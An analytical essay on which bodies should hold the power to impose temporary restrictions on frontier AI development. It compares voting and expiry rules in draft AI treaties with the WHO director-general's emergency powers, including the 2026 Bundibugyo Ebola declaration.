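# Who should be empowered to trigger provisional restrictions on new AI capabilities

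## What a trigger is and who could hold it

A provisional restriction is a temporary limit that an authority places on developing, training, deploying or transferring something before there is a permanent decision. A trigger is the legal power to bring such a restriction into force, and the trigger holder is the person or body with that power. The question of who should hold a trigger arises for AI because companies can build a model with a dangerous new capability, such as breaking into computer networks unaided, much faster than states can negotiate a rule about it.

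The first binding AI treaty illustrates the gap. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union, set up a committee to study the matter in September 2019 (Hoxtell, 2025, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*). Its ministers adopted the treaty text in May 2024. The first ratification came in May 2026, more than six and a half years after the work began.

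Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, states without a trigger will have to decide who may act during the crisis itself, when action is most urgent. A trigger lets them decide in advance, before anyone knows whose model will be restricted first.

### What a restriction could do

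One option is to pause a training run, the long computation on thousands of chips that builds a model from data. The developer saves the partly trained model and can resume later, so a pause mainly causes delay and leaves hardware idle. A treaty proposal summarised in *New AI safety treaty paper out* would give this power to an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would audit developers and have "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable".

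Lowering a compute threshold has a wider effect. Compute here means the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If an agreement requires a licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, a provisional restriction that lowers the threshold to 10^24 would also cover runs as small as one-tenth that size, including those of developers who have done nothing alarming. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for global thresholds and a procedure for lowering them gradually, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. A trigger holder could also lower a threshold in an emergency.

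A third kind of restriction bars a developer from releasing a finished model or transferring it to someone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) lists "release gate regulation" among the possible next steps for national law. Timing matters more here than with a pause, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), anyone may have a copy and no authority can recall them all.

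### Four powers inside one word

To say that some body "holds the trigger" can hide four separate powers.

Raising the alarm means formally declaring that a danger exists. An alarm may require governments to meet or to report what they know, but it does not require anyone to stop work. One example is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the head of the World Health Organization declares. Imposing the restriction is the actual trigger, and from then on developers, or the governments that regulate them, have a legal duty to stop. Confirming the restriction means deciding to extend it beyond its first period, by whatever vote or consent the confirmation rule requires. Ending it means lifting it early or declaring that the danger has passed.

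An agreement can give each power to a different body. A scientific panel might issue a warning, a director-general impose a restriction for some weeks, a council of governments confirm it, and a meeting of all the parties end it.

The split affects how much power the trigger gives its holder. A director-general who can impose a restriction for 30 days, but needs every government's consent to extend it, can guarantee only a 30-day delay. If the restriction instead continues until governments vote it down, the same official has far more power, even though the power to impose is unchanged. The power to end a restriction deserves the same attention, because a body that can lift one at any time can bargain over it, and the restricted company or state will lobby that body.

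### The candidates

A director-general heads the secretariat, the permanent staff of an international body, and can decide in an afternoon without waiting for national delegations to consult their governments. But the director-general depends on the states that a decision may offend. Member states usually choose this person for a fixed term, and they control the budget and any reappointment. The director-general has little beyond reputation and the text of the treaty to resist them with.

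A scientific panel is a standing group of experts who assess evidence and serve in a personal capacity, taking no instructions from their governments. States or the head of an international organisation appoint them, often from lists of nominees balanced by region and field. They formally answer to whoever appointed them, and in practice also to colleagues who can read and criticise their reasoning. The network of safety institutes in the treaty proposal above is also an expert trigger holder, but the institutes' staff work for governments.

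An executive council is a small group of member states that makes decisions between meetings of the conference of the parties, which includes all states bound by the treaty. The conference elects the council's members, though a treaty may reserve seats for the states with the most at stake. Members are represented by diplomats who take instructions from their own governments, but the council as a whole answers to the conference.

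A treaty can let a qualified group of parties act without the rest. The group can be a set number of states ("any five parties") or a category of them ("the states that host the largest data centres"). At the extreme, one state is enough. The group needs no appointment procedure or headquarters, and its members answer only to their own legislatures, voters or rulers. States outside the group may be bound by a restriction they had no say in.

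### How the holders decide

Unlike a single official, a panel, council or conference needs a voting rule, and the rule often matters more than the membership. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member formally objects. A simple majority requires more than half the votes, and a qualified majority requires a larger share, commonly two-thirds. A veto allows one member to block what the others support. Under a reversed default, the restriction takes effect or continues unless the body votes to stop it.

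If a council has *n* members and needs *q* votes to act, then any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block action. In a council of 30 where everyone votes, that is 31 − *q* members.

| Rule | Fewest members who can put or keep a restriction in force | Fewest members who can prevent or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 30 (none objecting) | 1 |
| Two-thirds majority to impose | 20 | 11 |
| Two-thirds majority, with a veto for two members | 20, including both veto holders | 1 veto holder |
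| Simple majority to impose | 16 | 15 |
| Reversed default, two-thirds majority to stop | 11 | 20 |

The second and last rows require the same majority and differ only in the default, yet a restriction needs 20 supporters in the second row and only 11 in the last. Where the rule counts votes against the whole membership, a government that abstains also helps whichever outcome happens by default. Under a reversed default, a state that can veto the lifting of a restriction can keep it in place even if every other state wants it to end.

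Two further devices limit the effect of a decision after it has been made. With an expiry date, the restriction lapses on a set day unless the responsible body confirms it. An opt-out lets a party declare, normally within a fixed period, that a decision does not bind it. Opt-outs make states more willing to join, because joining is less risky. But only a few countries host the largest AI training runs, and if one of them opts out, the restriction may not cover the run that prompted it.

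### Four tests

Hoxtell, assessing the Council of Europe treaty, judges institutions by how robust, effective and democratic they are. Those criteria suit a whole treaty, but choosing who holds a trigger calls for four narrower tests. Each test has a question that someone could answer from records.

*Speed* is the number of days between the first solid evidence of a dangerous capability and a restriction that binds the developer. The count should start when a tester or company has the finding, not when the trigger holder hears of it, because slow reporting delays the restriction even if the trigger holder acts quickly. It should stop only when the restriction is binding, because a decision that each government must first turn into national law can take months longer to bind the developer.

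*Legitimacy* depends on whether the states under the restriction consented to the procedure and could present their case, and whether the holder publishes reasons that another body can review. This is close to what Hoxtell calls democracy, which covers inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. A government that dislikes a decision may still accept it if these conditions hold.

*Great-power acceptance* is measured by whether the United States and China have ratified an agreement that gives a comparable holder comparable power, and whether they complied when a decision went against them. Ratification is stronger evidence than signature, and compliance against their own interests is the strongest. Hoxtell's account of the Council of Europe talks shows that winning acceptance can require concessions. American negotiators pushed for a treaty on governments' own use of AI, and European negotiators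 accepted a looser text to attract more countries, though China took no part.

*Resistance to capture.* Has the holder ever decided against the interests of those best placed to influence it? Capture is control or undue influence over a decision-maker. AI companies are one of three sources of it. They own the models, run many of the tests and employ much of the expertise, so a holder may see only the evidence they choose to share. Hoxtell reports concern that the power concentrated in large companies threatens states' ability to hold them to account. The warning signs are panel members who were recently paid by the industry and a holder with no right to inspect models itself.

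A powerful state can capture the body through appointments, funding and the threat to leave. It may want to shield its own companies or to have a rival's restricted, and seeking restrictions on a rival can look like diligence. One useful check is the share of the budget that comes from the largest contributor. The body's own staff can also capture it. Officials may prolong a restriction because it justifies their jobs, or keep quiet about a danger to stay on good terms with member states. Useful checks here are how often restrictions end on time and how often warnings from junior staff reach the top.

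### Who has this power over AI now

No global agreement now gives anyone the power to trigger provisional restrictions on AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence comes closest. It is open to states outside Europe, but it leaves restrictions to its parties. Article 16 obliges each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). A party that sees no such incompatibility need not restrict anything, and no international body can overrule it.

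The convention also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so most training runs would fall outside it. The conference of the parties consults and makes recommendations. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it whenever necessary, and also when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers requests it. Convening the conference could serve as a limited warning, but nothing in its mandate lets it impose a restriction.

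The treaty also does not bind anyone yet. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification, by the European Union. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

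Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published, on 21 September. They asked UN members to consider founding an institution that would write common standards, help states check one another's compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The institution would have the power to raise an alarm but no stated power to impose restrictions. The American and Chinese governments did not sign.

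Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan thought it too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake, but wanted "mechanisms to intervene" when autonomous systems misbehave. A provisional restriction might fit both positions, since it stops one capability for a limited time.

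The commitments that followed were about testing and cooperation. In October the White House and several leading AI companies issued a joint commitment, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as voluntary and as a path towards self-regulation. On 9 November governments, researchers and companies met in Paris and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). Their declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Better testing would give a future trigger holder evidence to act on.

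National governments are better placed to hold a trigger. The Institute for Law & AI surveyed existing American laws that might apply to dangerous frontier models, and the ones it found most promising include the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The US government could try to use those powers without asking any other country.

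## Draft AI treaties that let a director-general act first

Several draft treaties would create a power to trigger restrictions on AI. Two come from people linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how advanced AI could escape human control. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "book draft") accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In November 2025, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published another version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This "two-power draft" keeps much of the book draft's wording but gives control to the United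 States and China.

Both drafts would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before starting it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. The drafts would also limit research into better training methods. The director-general's trigger would therefore tighten rules that are already strict.

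### Thirty days without a vote

Article III of each draft lets the director-general immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research "in the case where inaction poses a security risk." These changes expire after thirty days unless an executive council approves them.

The director-general needs no prior agreement from governments or scientists, and apparently decides alone whether inaction poses a risk. Article III sets no standard of evidence and does not require published reasons, which makes this power less legitimate. A director-general could immediately cut the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, but governments would have to enforce the new limit, so a developer would have to stop only once its own government told it to. Neither Article III nor Article IV, which covers training, gives governments a deadline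 for enforcing it.

Thirty days is long compared with the runs the drafts allow. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, so a run at the 10^24 limit would take about a week on 1,600 of them, if the larger cluster were equally efficient. But the period is short for diplomacy, and the secretary-general of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, can impose emergency measures for up to 90 days.

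A council could lower the thresholds at ordinary meetings to keep up with gradual progress, but a sudden advance might require an official who can act sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a threshold would have to drop by only about 9% a month to keep out the same models. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to the same research. After another discovery of that size, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10^23 to have the same effect, and there might be little warning.

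Other proposals rely on scheduled reviews. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023. One, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, but the threshold could be three times too high by then. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Even that could be too slow after a sudden advance.

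### Fifteen votes or two

The drafts differ most in who confirms the change. The book draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom), and the other ten go to elected members from different regions. The council first tries to reach consensus. If it hasn't after 24 hours, it votes, and the change stands if a majority of members "present and voting" support it.

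The quorum is two-thirds, or ten members. If all 15 vote, eight can confirm a restriction. If only ten attend and all of them vote, six are enough. The number can fall further if members abstain, since international bodies do not usually count an abstaining member as "voting". In their notes, though, the drafters describe the requirement as a simple majority of "Executive Council members", which would always mean eight votes. Under that reading, a restriction would end if the vote were only 6–4 in favour.

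No permanent member has a veto. If the United States and China both voted against a restriction, eight of the other 13 members could outvote them, and eight of the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones.

Opponents could end a restriction more easily by skipping the vote than by voting against it. If six members are absent, the remaining nine fall short of the quorum, so the council cannot vote and the restriction lapses on day thirty. Voting it down at a full meeting would take eight members. The five permanent members would need one elected member to join their boycott. A treaty could remove this loophole by dropping the quorum for emergency votes.

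In the two-power draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and every "proactive" decision requires consensus. A restriction therefore lapses after day thirty unless both approve it. The council can admit more members, but each would also have a veto.

| | Book draft | Two-power draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members | United States and China, with room to expand |
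| Votes needed to confirm | 8 if all vote, 6 if only ten attend and all vote | Both |
| Fewest members who can make the change lapse | 6, by staying away | 1 |
| Can a great power be outvoted? | Yes | No |
| Votes needed to remove the director-general | 10 if all vote | Both, if removal counts as a "proactive" decision |
| Who pays the regular budget | All parties | Council members |

Both councils appoint the director-general for four years, renewable once, and can recall that person early. The book draft requires a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall, which is ten votes at a full meeting. A director-general can therefore keep the job even if all five great powers want a recall.

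The two-power draft clearly gives its director-general less protection against capture. Neither government could dismiss the director-general alone if recall needs consensus, but either could refuse a second term and then reject every proposed successor. Article III does not provide for an acting head, so a long dispute could leave nobody able to trigger restrictions. The two governments also have financial leverage because they pay the whole regular budget. The larger contributor covers at least half of it, and either can block it by withholding consent.

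Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that American and Chinese developers are at the frontier and that an agreement needing few approvals is easier to change. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. On this view, a restriction would achieve little if either country ignored it, so the treaty may as well give both a veto.

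*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a draft treaty to show what might be possible if world leaders recognised the danger. It borrows the agency's structure from the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and the voting rules from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It argues for a strong secretariat because a secretariat can decide quickly, and because technical experts may not trust politicians to settle difficult technical questions. It concedes that governments may not want to give technical experts so much power, or may doubt that the agency could stay independent of its strongest members. The treaty's notes sketch a US–China treaty as an alternative.

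The book draft is much better at keeping a justified restriction in force, but it would require Washington and Beijing to do without the veto they have in the Security Council. Leaving would not help a government that had just lost a vote, because withdrawal takes 12 months' notice, and during that time the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters to approved control or make them permanently unusable. A great power would probably refuse to join on those terms. It is easier to imagine the two governments signing the two-power draft, though Scher and colleagues wrote, before the slowdown proposals of 2026, that the political will for it did not yet exist.

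### Could a veto come before day thirty?

The two-power draft leaves unclear whether a council member can veto an emergency change during its first thirty days. One clause of Article III gives each council member a veto over decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, which the director-general heads. Another clause provides that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only in relation to what happens after that.

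The director-general's power depends largely on when the veto applies. If it applies from the start, the United States or China could cancel a restriction within the hour, and the director-general could not guarantee any delay. If it applies only once the thirty days end, the director-general could impose a month's halt on either country against its will.

The treaty's wording favours reading the thirty days as protected from a veto. Lawyers generally let a specific rule override a general one, and it would be odd to fix a period that one member could reduce to nothing. But the notes support the opposite reading. Scher and colleagues praise the technical body's speed there, and add that its decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", with no exception for emergencies. A government whose leading company had just had a training run halted would quote that line. One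 more sentence in the treaty would settle the question, though negotiators might well fight over that sentence more than over the number of days.

The book draft avoids this problem because no member has a veto, but it leaves open whether a restriction ends immediately if the council rejects it on, say, day two.

Repeated use is a problem for both drafts. Article III does not expressly stop a director-general from reissuing the same change on day 31 and again a month later. A council could respond by recalling the director-general, but that takes ten votes at a full meeting under the book draft and probably the agreement of both governments under the two-power draft. A rule against reissuing a lapsed restriction without new evidence would be simpler.

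### A pause with no time limit

Article IV of both drafts contains another trigger. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause to a training run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. The pause has no expiry date or confirmation vote, and the article does not define "worrisome" or "class".

This power overlaps with the thirty-day power to lower the threshold. Suppose a new training method makes runs of 10^23 FLOP dangerous. The director-general could lower the threshold, with a council vote a month later. Alternatively, the agency could declare all monitored runs above 10^23 FLOP a class and pause them indefinitely. The effect on developers would be the same, and a director-general who expected to lose the council vote would have good reason to choose the pause.

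Under the book draft, a pause therefore stays in place, in effect, until someone acts to end it, so the thirty-day limit matters much less than it seems to. The council oversees the secretariat, so a majority might be able to cancel a pause, but the draft does not make this explicit. The only certain remedy is to replace the director-general.

The pause is weaker under the two-power draft because the technical body orders it, and each council member can veto that body's decisions. If the thirty days are protected from the veto, lowering a threshold might restrain a great power for longer than a pause would.

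The thirty-day power also covers training runs too small to report, chip clusters below the monitoring limit, and dangerous research, which the pause clause does not reach because it deals with monitored training. Scher and colleagues consider research limits essential because better algorithms could otherwise make up for restrictions on hardware.

The two-power draft also requires American and Chinese inspectors to both be on site and approve in writing every run above 10^22 FLOP in any member country before it begins. Either can refuse or demand changes, so each government can stop a rival's next run without persuading the director-general. Each can also use its council veto to protect its own run once it is under way. It would therefore be harder to act on a warning sign halfway through training than on a suspicion beforehand, even though the evidence is likely to be better by then.

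In the book draft, a proposed training run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days. The agency can extend its review any number of times, though developers' governments can appeal to the director-general or the council against excessive delay. Exemptions from the training limits need a two-thirds vote of the council, which is ten votes at a full meeting. Confirming a tightening takes eight, so the rules lean towards restriction.

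All these powers depend on someone being able to recognise a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science, in which a small change to the wording of a question can alter the result. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model which fails a test of dangerous capability is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would start by asking what evidence would convince policymakers to halt development, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with an AI model could build a bioweapon. Such a trial would make a pause easier to defend but would also delay it.

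Scher and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. Because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, they would set low limits in advance rather than rely on a warning. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to use, stopping further training is not enough, and governments would need more intrusive controls on how people run it. If Scher and colleagues are right, the standing ban provides most of the protection and the emergency power supplements it. Anyone who rejects the ban as too burdensome must rely much more on tests and on the trigger.

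They also answer the objection that such an agreement would help authoritarian governments. Without it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, a greater concentration of power than the treaty would create. They suggest that shared control between states, narrowly defined powers and transparency could limit abuse. Article III provides shared control after thirty days, but "security risk" is a broad term, and the emergency clause does not require transparency.

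### Safety institutes, regulators and off-switches

The trigger would have a larger role under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises. Scholefield and colleagues would let developers train very large models as long as they passed audits. National AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, test models above it during training, and decide whether the risk was acceptable. The proposal relies on these institutes because governments already have them and the British and American ones have tested models together.

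The network's "authority to pause" is narrower than the phrase suggests, because only a government can halt development. Once the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the member states "should ensure" that development stops, and those states bear the final responsibility for enforcement. The recommendations include no deadline for governments to act, no expiry date for the pause, and no voting rule for cases where the institutes disagree.

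The institutes might disagree often. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that an institute may get close access only to models built in its own country, and that the others would have to accept its results. In practice the American institute would decide whether to trigger restrictions on American models, while working for a government that may want American companies to win. China had no single official institute in early 2025, but researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The treaty would have to specify which of them could make a binding finding.

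It also leaves unclear whether the duty to pause applies when the institutes are unsure if a model poses an unacceptable risk, which may be the most common case in an emergency. The institutes "should be convinced" that the model does not pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but the duty to pause arises only when they determine that it does.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. It starts with national laws, then adds international institutions to stop those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. At the national level, an AI Safety Board would define the thresholds and capabilities that require a licence. The regulator could also prohibit a system from accessing outside networks, even where someone had authorised it. These bodies could act without waiting for other countries to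 vote, but their orders would apply only within their own country.

In an emergency, the plan relies on the developer or the company supplying the computing power to shut a model down. One reader objected that they may hesitate because they have the most to lose from a shutdown. The reader would let the regulator shut models down instead, and let companies sue for damages if it acted needlessly. That seems better, since the decision would no longer rest with the companies that stand to lose most, and the regulator would still have a reason to be careful. Other critics doubted the plan's ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. They thought it would be too unpopular to enact, or too weak to be useful if lawmakers softened it, and one of them preferred rules that respond to evidence as it appears.

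The most widely shared trigger is in a multi-sovereign proposal that would give every participating nation some power to halt dangerous development. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure sites and could cut off anyone who misused it. Member states would separately control remote off-switches, which a minority of perhaps 30% could activate together. With 100 members, a shutdown could then be prevented only if 71 refused to take part. The threshold is low so that a group of states cannot shield a dangerous project, and so that the switches still work if a powerful government has taken control of the organisation.

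But most countries have no leading AI company, and 30 of them could halt American or Chinese development with little harm to themselves. They might do so because of a real danger or to get a larger share of the benefits. Neither great power seems likely to accept that. The proposal's last resort is an attack on the data centres by a state capable of it.

The MIRI-linked drafts also let states act alone. Under Article XII of the book draft, a party can take "Protective Actions" against efforts to build superintelligence. It must publicly explain the action at the start or as soon as security permits, and the council reviews it only afterwards. The drafters note that concentrating chips in declared facilities would make them easier to destroy as well as to inspect. Their example is Iran, which agreed to keep its working uranium centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, the sites that Israel and the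 United States struck in June 2025.

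## The WHO director-general and health emergencies

Nobody yet has the emergency power that the draft AI treaties describe, but the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) has a partial equivalent for health emergencies. The International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, let the director-general declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) without a vote of member states. The declaration leads to advice but does not oblige any government to impose restrictions, which probably helps explain why 197 parties accept rules that let one official make it.

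### Articles 12, 48 and 49

The Regulations define a PHEIC as "an extraordinary event" that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Governments must tell WHO about any event that might qualify within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO can also use reports from other sources, but must first ask the government concerned to verify them. That government has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

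When the director-general believes that an emergency is under way, Article 12 requires the director-general to consult the state where it is happening. If the state agrees, the director-general asks the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, what WHO should recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the director-general must ask the committee, under Article 49, whether there is an emergency. The state can present its case to the committee but cannot seek a postponement. The committee gives its views, and the director-general makes the final decision. The state can therefore delay a declaration by two days plus the time the committee takes to meet, but it cannot veto the declaration.

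Article 48 gives the director-general a good deal of influence over the committee. The director-general picks its members for each emergency from a roster of experts, which includes one expert for every state that asks. At least one committee member should be nominated by the affected state. The committee advises on whether an emergency exists, whether it has ended and what to recommend. Governments vote on the findings of WHO's expert committee on drugs, but they do not vote at any stage of the emergency process.

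The director-general must send every party the decision, the supporting evidence, the committee's views and the names of its members. Temporary recommendations can cover quarantine, screening of travellers or refusal of entry, but the Regulations define them as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months unless the director-general extends them, and cannot continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly (the meeting of WHO's member states) after the declaration. The emergency itself has no expiry date and lasts until the director-general, after hearing the committee and the affected states, declares it over. According to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee*, the director-general kept the West African Ebola emergency in place from 8 August 2014 to 29 March 2016, and the committee met nine times in that period.

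The director-general thus has the powers to raise the alarm, extend the advice and end both. Nobody has the power to impose.

### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness that was killing people, including health workers, in Mongbwalu, a town in Ituri province in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Ten days later, a Congolese laboratory found Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus, in 8 of 13 samples, as *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence* recounts. The DRC declared an outbreak the same day, and Uganda confirmed that a Congolese traveller who had died in Kampala had been infected.

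The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC on 17 May, 12 days after the alert and two days after the laboratory result. The counts at that point were small. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri, plus two confirmed cases in Kampala with no apparent link to each other. But the high share of positive samples suggested a much larger outbreak, and no vaccine or treatment for this virus had been approved.

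Tedros had consulted the health ministers of both countries but had not convened the committee. He told reporters on 20 May that no director-general had ever declared a PHEIC before convening the committee, and that he had done so because of "the need for urgent action" (WHO, 2026). By then the DRC had 51 confirmed cases, and the two countries had almost 600 suspected cases and 139 suspected deaths. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, said that "our prime aim was to support the decision" and to decide whether the event was an emergency (Anderson, 2026, *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk*). Experts who meet two days after a global emergency is declared would find it awkward to say that the declaration was wrong, so the committee was a weaker check than it would have been beforehand.

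The statement that raised the alarm on 17 May contained only "WHO advice", because formal recommendations have to go through the committee. Those followed on 22 May (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

If Tedros had waited for the committee, and it had still met on the same day, the declaration would have come two days later. Most of the delay had other causes. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* estimates that the virus spread for about five weeks before anyone confirmed it, and a WHO official quoted by Anderson thought the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. The usual Ebola test, designed for the more common Zaire species, had missed the virus, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to a laboratory in Kinshasa, the only one in the country that could test for it. Early symptoms looked like malaria or typhoid, and fighting had driven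 health workers from their posts.

Earlier declarations were slower. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* dates the West African epidemic from 2013, so at least seven months passed before the director-general, on the committee's advice, declared an emergency in August 2014. Some of that time passed before anyone recognised the disease, so the interval does not show how much of the delay was due to the committee. Official reviews after the Covid-19 pandemic concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. Berman and Sharma (2024) summarise those reviews in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations* and write that "precious time was lost" to the Regulations' procedures.

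### Was it lawful to declare first?

One paragraph of Article 12 lists the committee's advice among the things that the director-general "shall consider" in deciding whether an emergency exists. On 17 May the committee had given no advice. The statement issued that day mentions information from the two governments, scientific evidence and an assessment of the risks, but nothing from the committee. A government that wanted to contest the declaration could start with the missing advice.

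Tedros relied on another paragraph of the same article, which covers cases where the affected state agrees. It requires the director-general to seek the committee's views on recommendations, but does not mention its views on whether there is an emergency. This defence looks stronger, because if the committee always had to advise first, there would be little point in a separate procedure for disagreements. In *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal researcher Reza Khabook also praises the declaration for its swiftness and grounding in procedure, and argues that it was not unilateral because the director-general had to consult the affected states.

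The defence works only because both governments agreed. The fastest route to a PHEIC requires the consent of the state with the most to lose from it. If the DRC had objected, Tedros would have had to wait up to 48 hours and then put the question to the committee.

### What governments did with the advice

On 17 May, WHO advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, since restrictions push people towards unmonitored crossings. The recommendations of 22 May did not support suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries.

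Several governments did so anyway. Within days of the declaration, the United States barred nationals of the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan from entering, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days, as Völkerrechtsblog reports. Uganda, which had agreed to the declaration, closed its border with the DRC on 27 May, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* (2026).

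Article 43 allows governments to go further than WHO recommends if they rely on scientific evidence and choose measures no more restrictive than the reasonable alternatives. If a measure significantly disrupts travel or trade, they must explain it to WHO within 48 hours of introducing it. Khabook argues that blanket bans are hard to reconcile with these conditions, because bans tend to delay the spread of disease rather than prevent it. Khabook also writes that states must revise or remove measures that WHO finds unjustified, but Article 43 does not require this. WHO "may request" that a state reconsider, and the state must review its own measure within three months, but the article does not let WHO cancel the measure.

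Governments that ignored WHO's advice in 2026 mostly imposed more restrictions than it wanted. Governments that ignored an AI alert would probably impose too few, by letting their own companies carry on. A travel ban hurts foreigners and reassures voters, while a halt to a training run hurts a domestic industry for a benefit that the whole world shares. The response to Ebola is therefore little evidence of whether governments would follow advice to stop their own developers.

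Some of WHO's advice took effect. WHO had advised considering the postponement of mass gatherings, and Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people. Uganda's outbreak ended on 27 August after 20 confirmed cases, while the DRC had 7,890 by 23 September, according to *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*. By 17 November the DRC's total was 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Tedros extended the emergency on 18 November. Both countries were under the same emergency declaration from the first day, so the difference between them came from what happened within each country, and a quick declaration could not make up for war or the lack of a vaccine.

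### The 2024 amendments

Criticism of WHO's response to Covid-19 led governments to renegotiate the Regulations. The United States started the process in January 2022 with a broad package of proposals, and other governments followed with more than 300 submissions. The World Health Assembly adopted a much shorter list of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025.

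The main change to the alarm was a new top level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely across several countries, is overwhelming their health systems and is causing serious social or economic disruption. For each of these conditions, a high risk is enough. The event must also require rapid international action involving whole governments. The director-general declares it by the same procedure as an ordinary PHEIC, and the resulting recommendations are also non-binding. Tedros decided in May 2026 that the Ebola outbreak did not meet the definition.

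Many experts had asked for a lower level instead. Berman and Sharma describe the complaint that a yes-or-no PHEIC gives no warning until a disease is already an emergency. One proposal had three levels: a dangerous outbreak in one country that might spread, limited spread in several countries, and large clusters in several countries with continuing local transmission. Governments also considered and rejected an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC, so the amendments added a higher level of alarm without providing an earlier one.

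An independent panel had also recommended that WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks without governments' prior approval. The amended Regulations still require WHO to seek verification from the state concerned and limit what it can pass on before a declaration. Berman and Sharma call the new mechanisms mostly "soft, consultative, or voluntary" and conclude that states can agree on uncontentious matters if they are not subject to strict enforcement.

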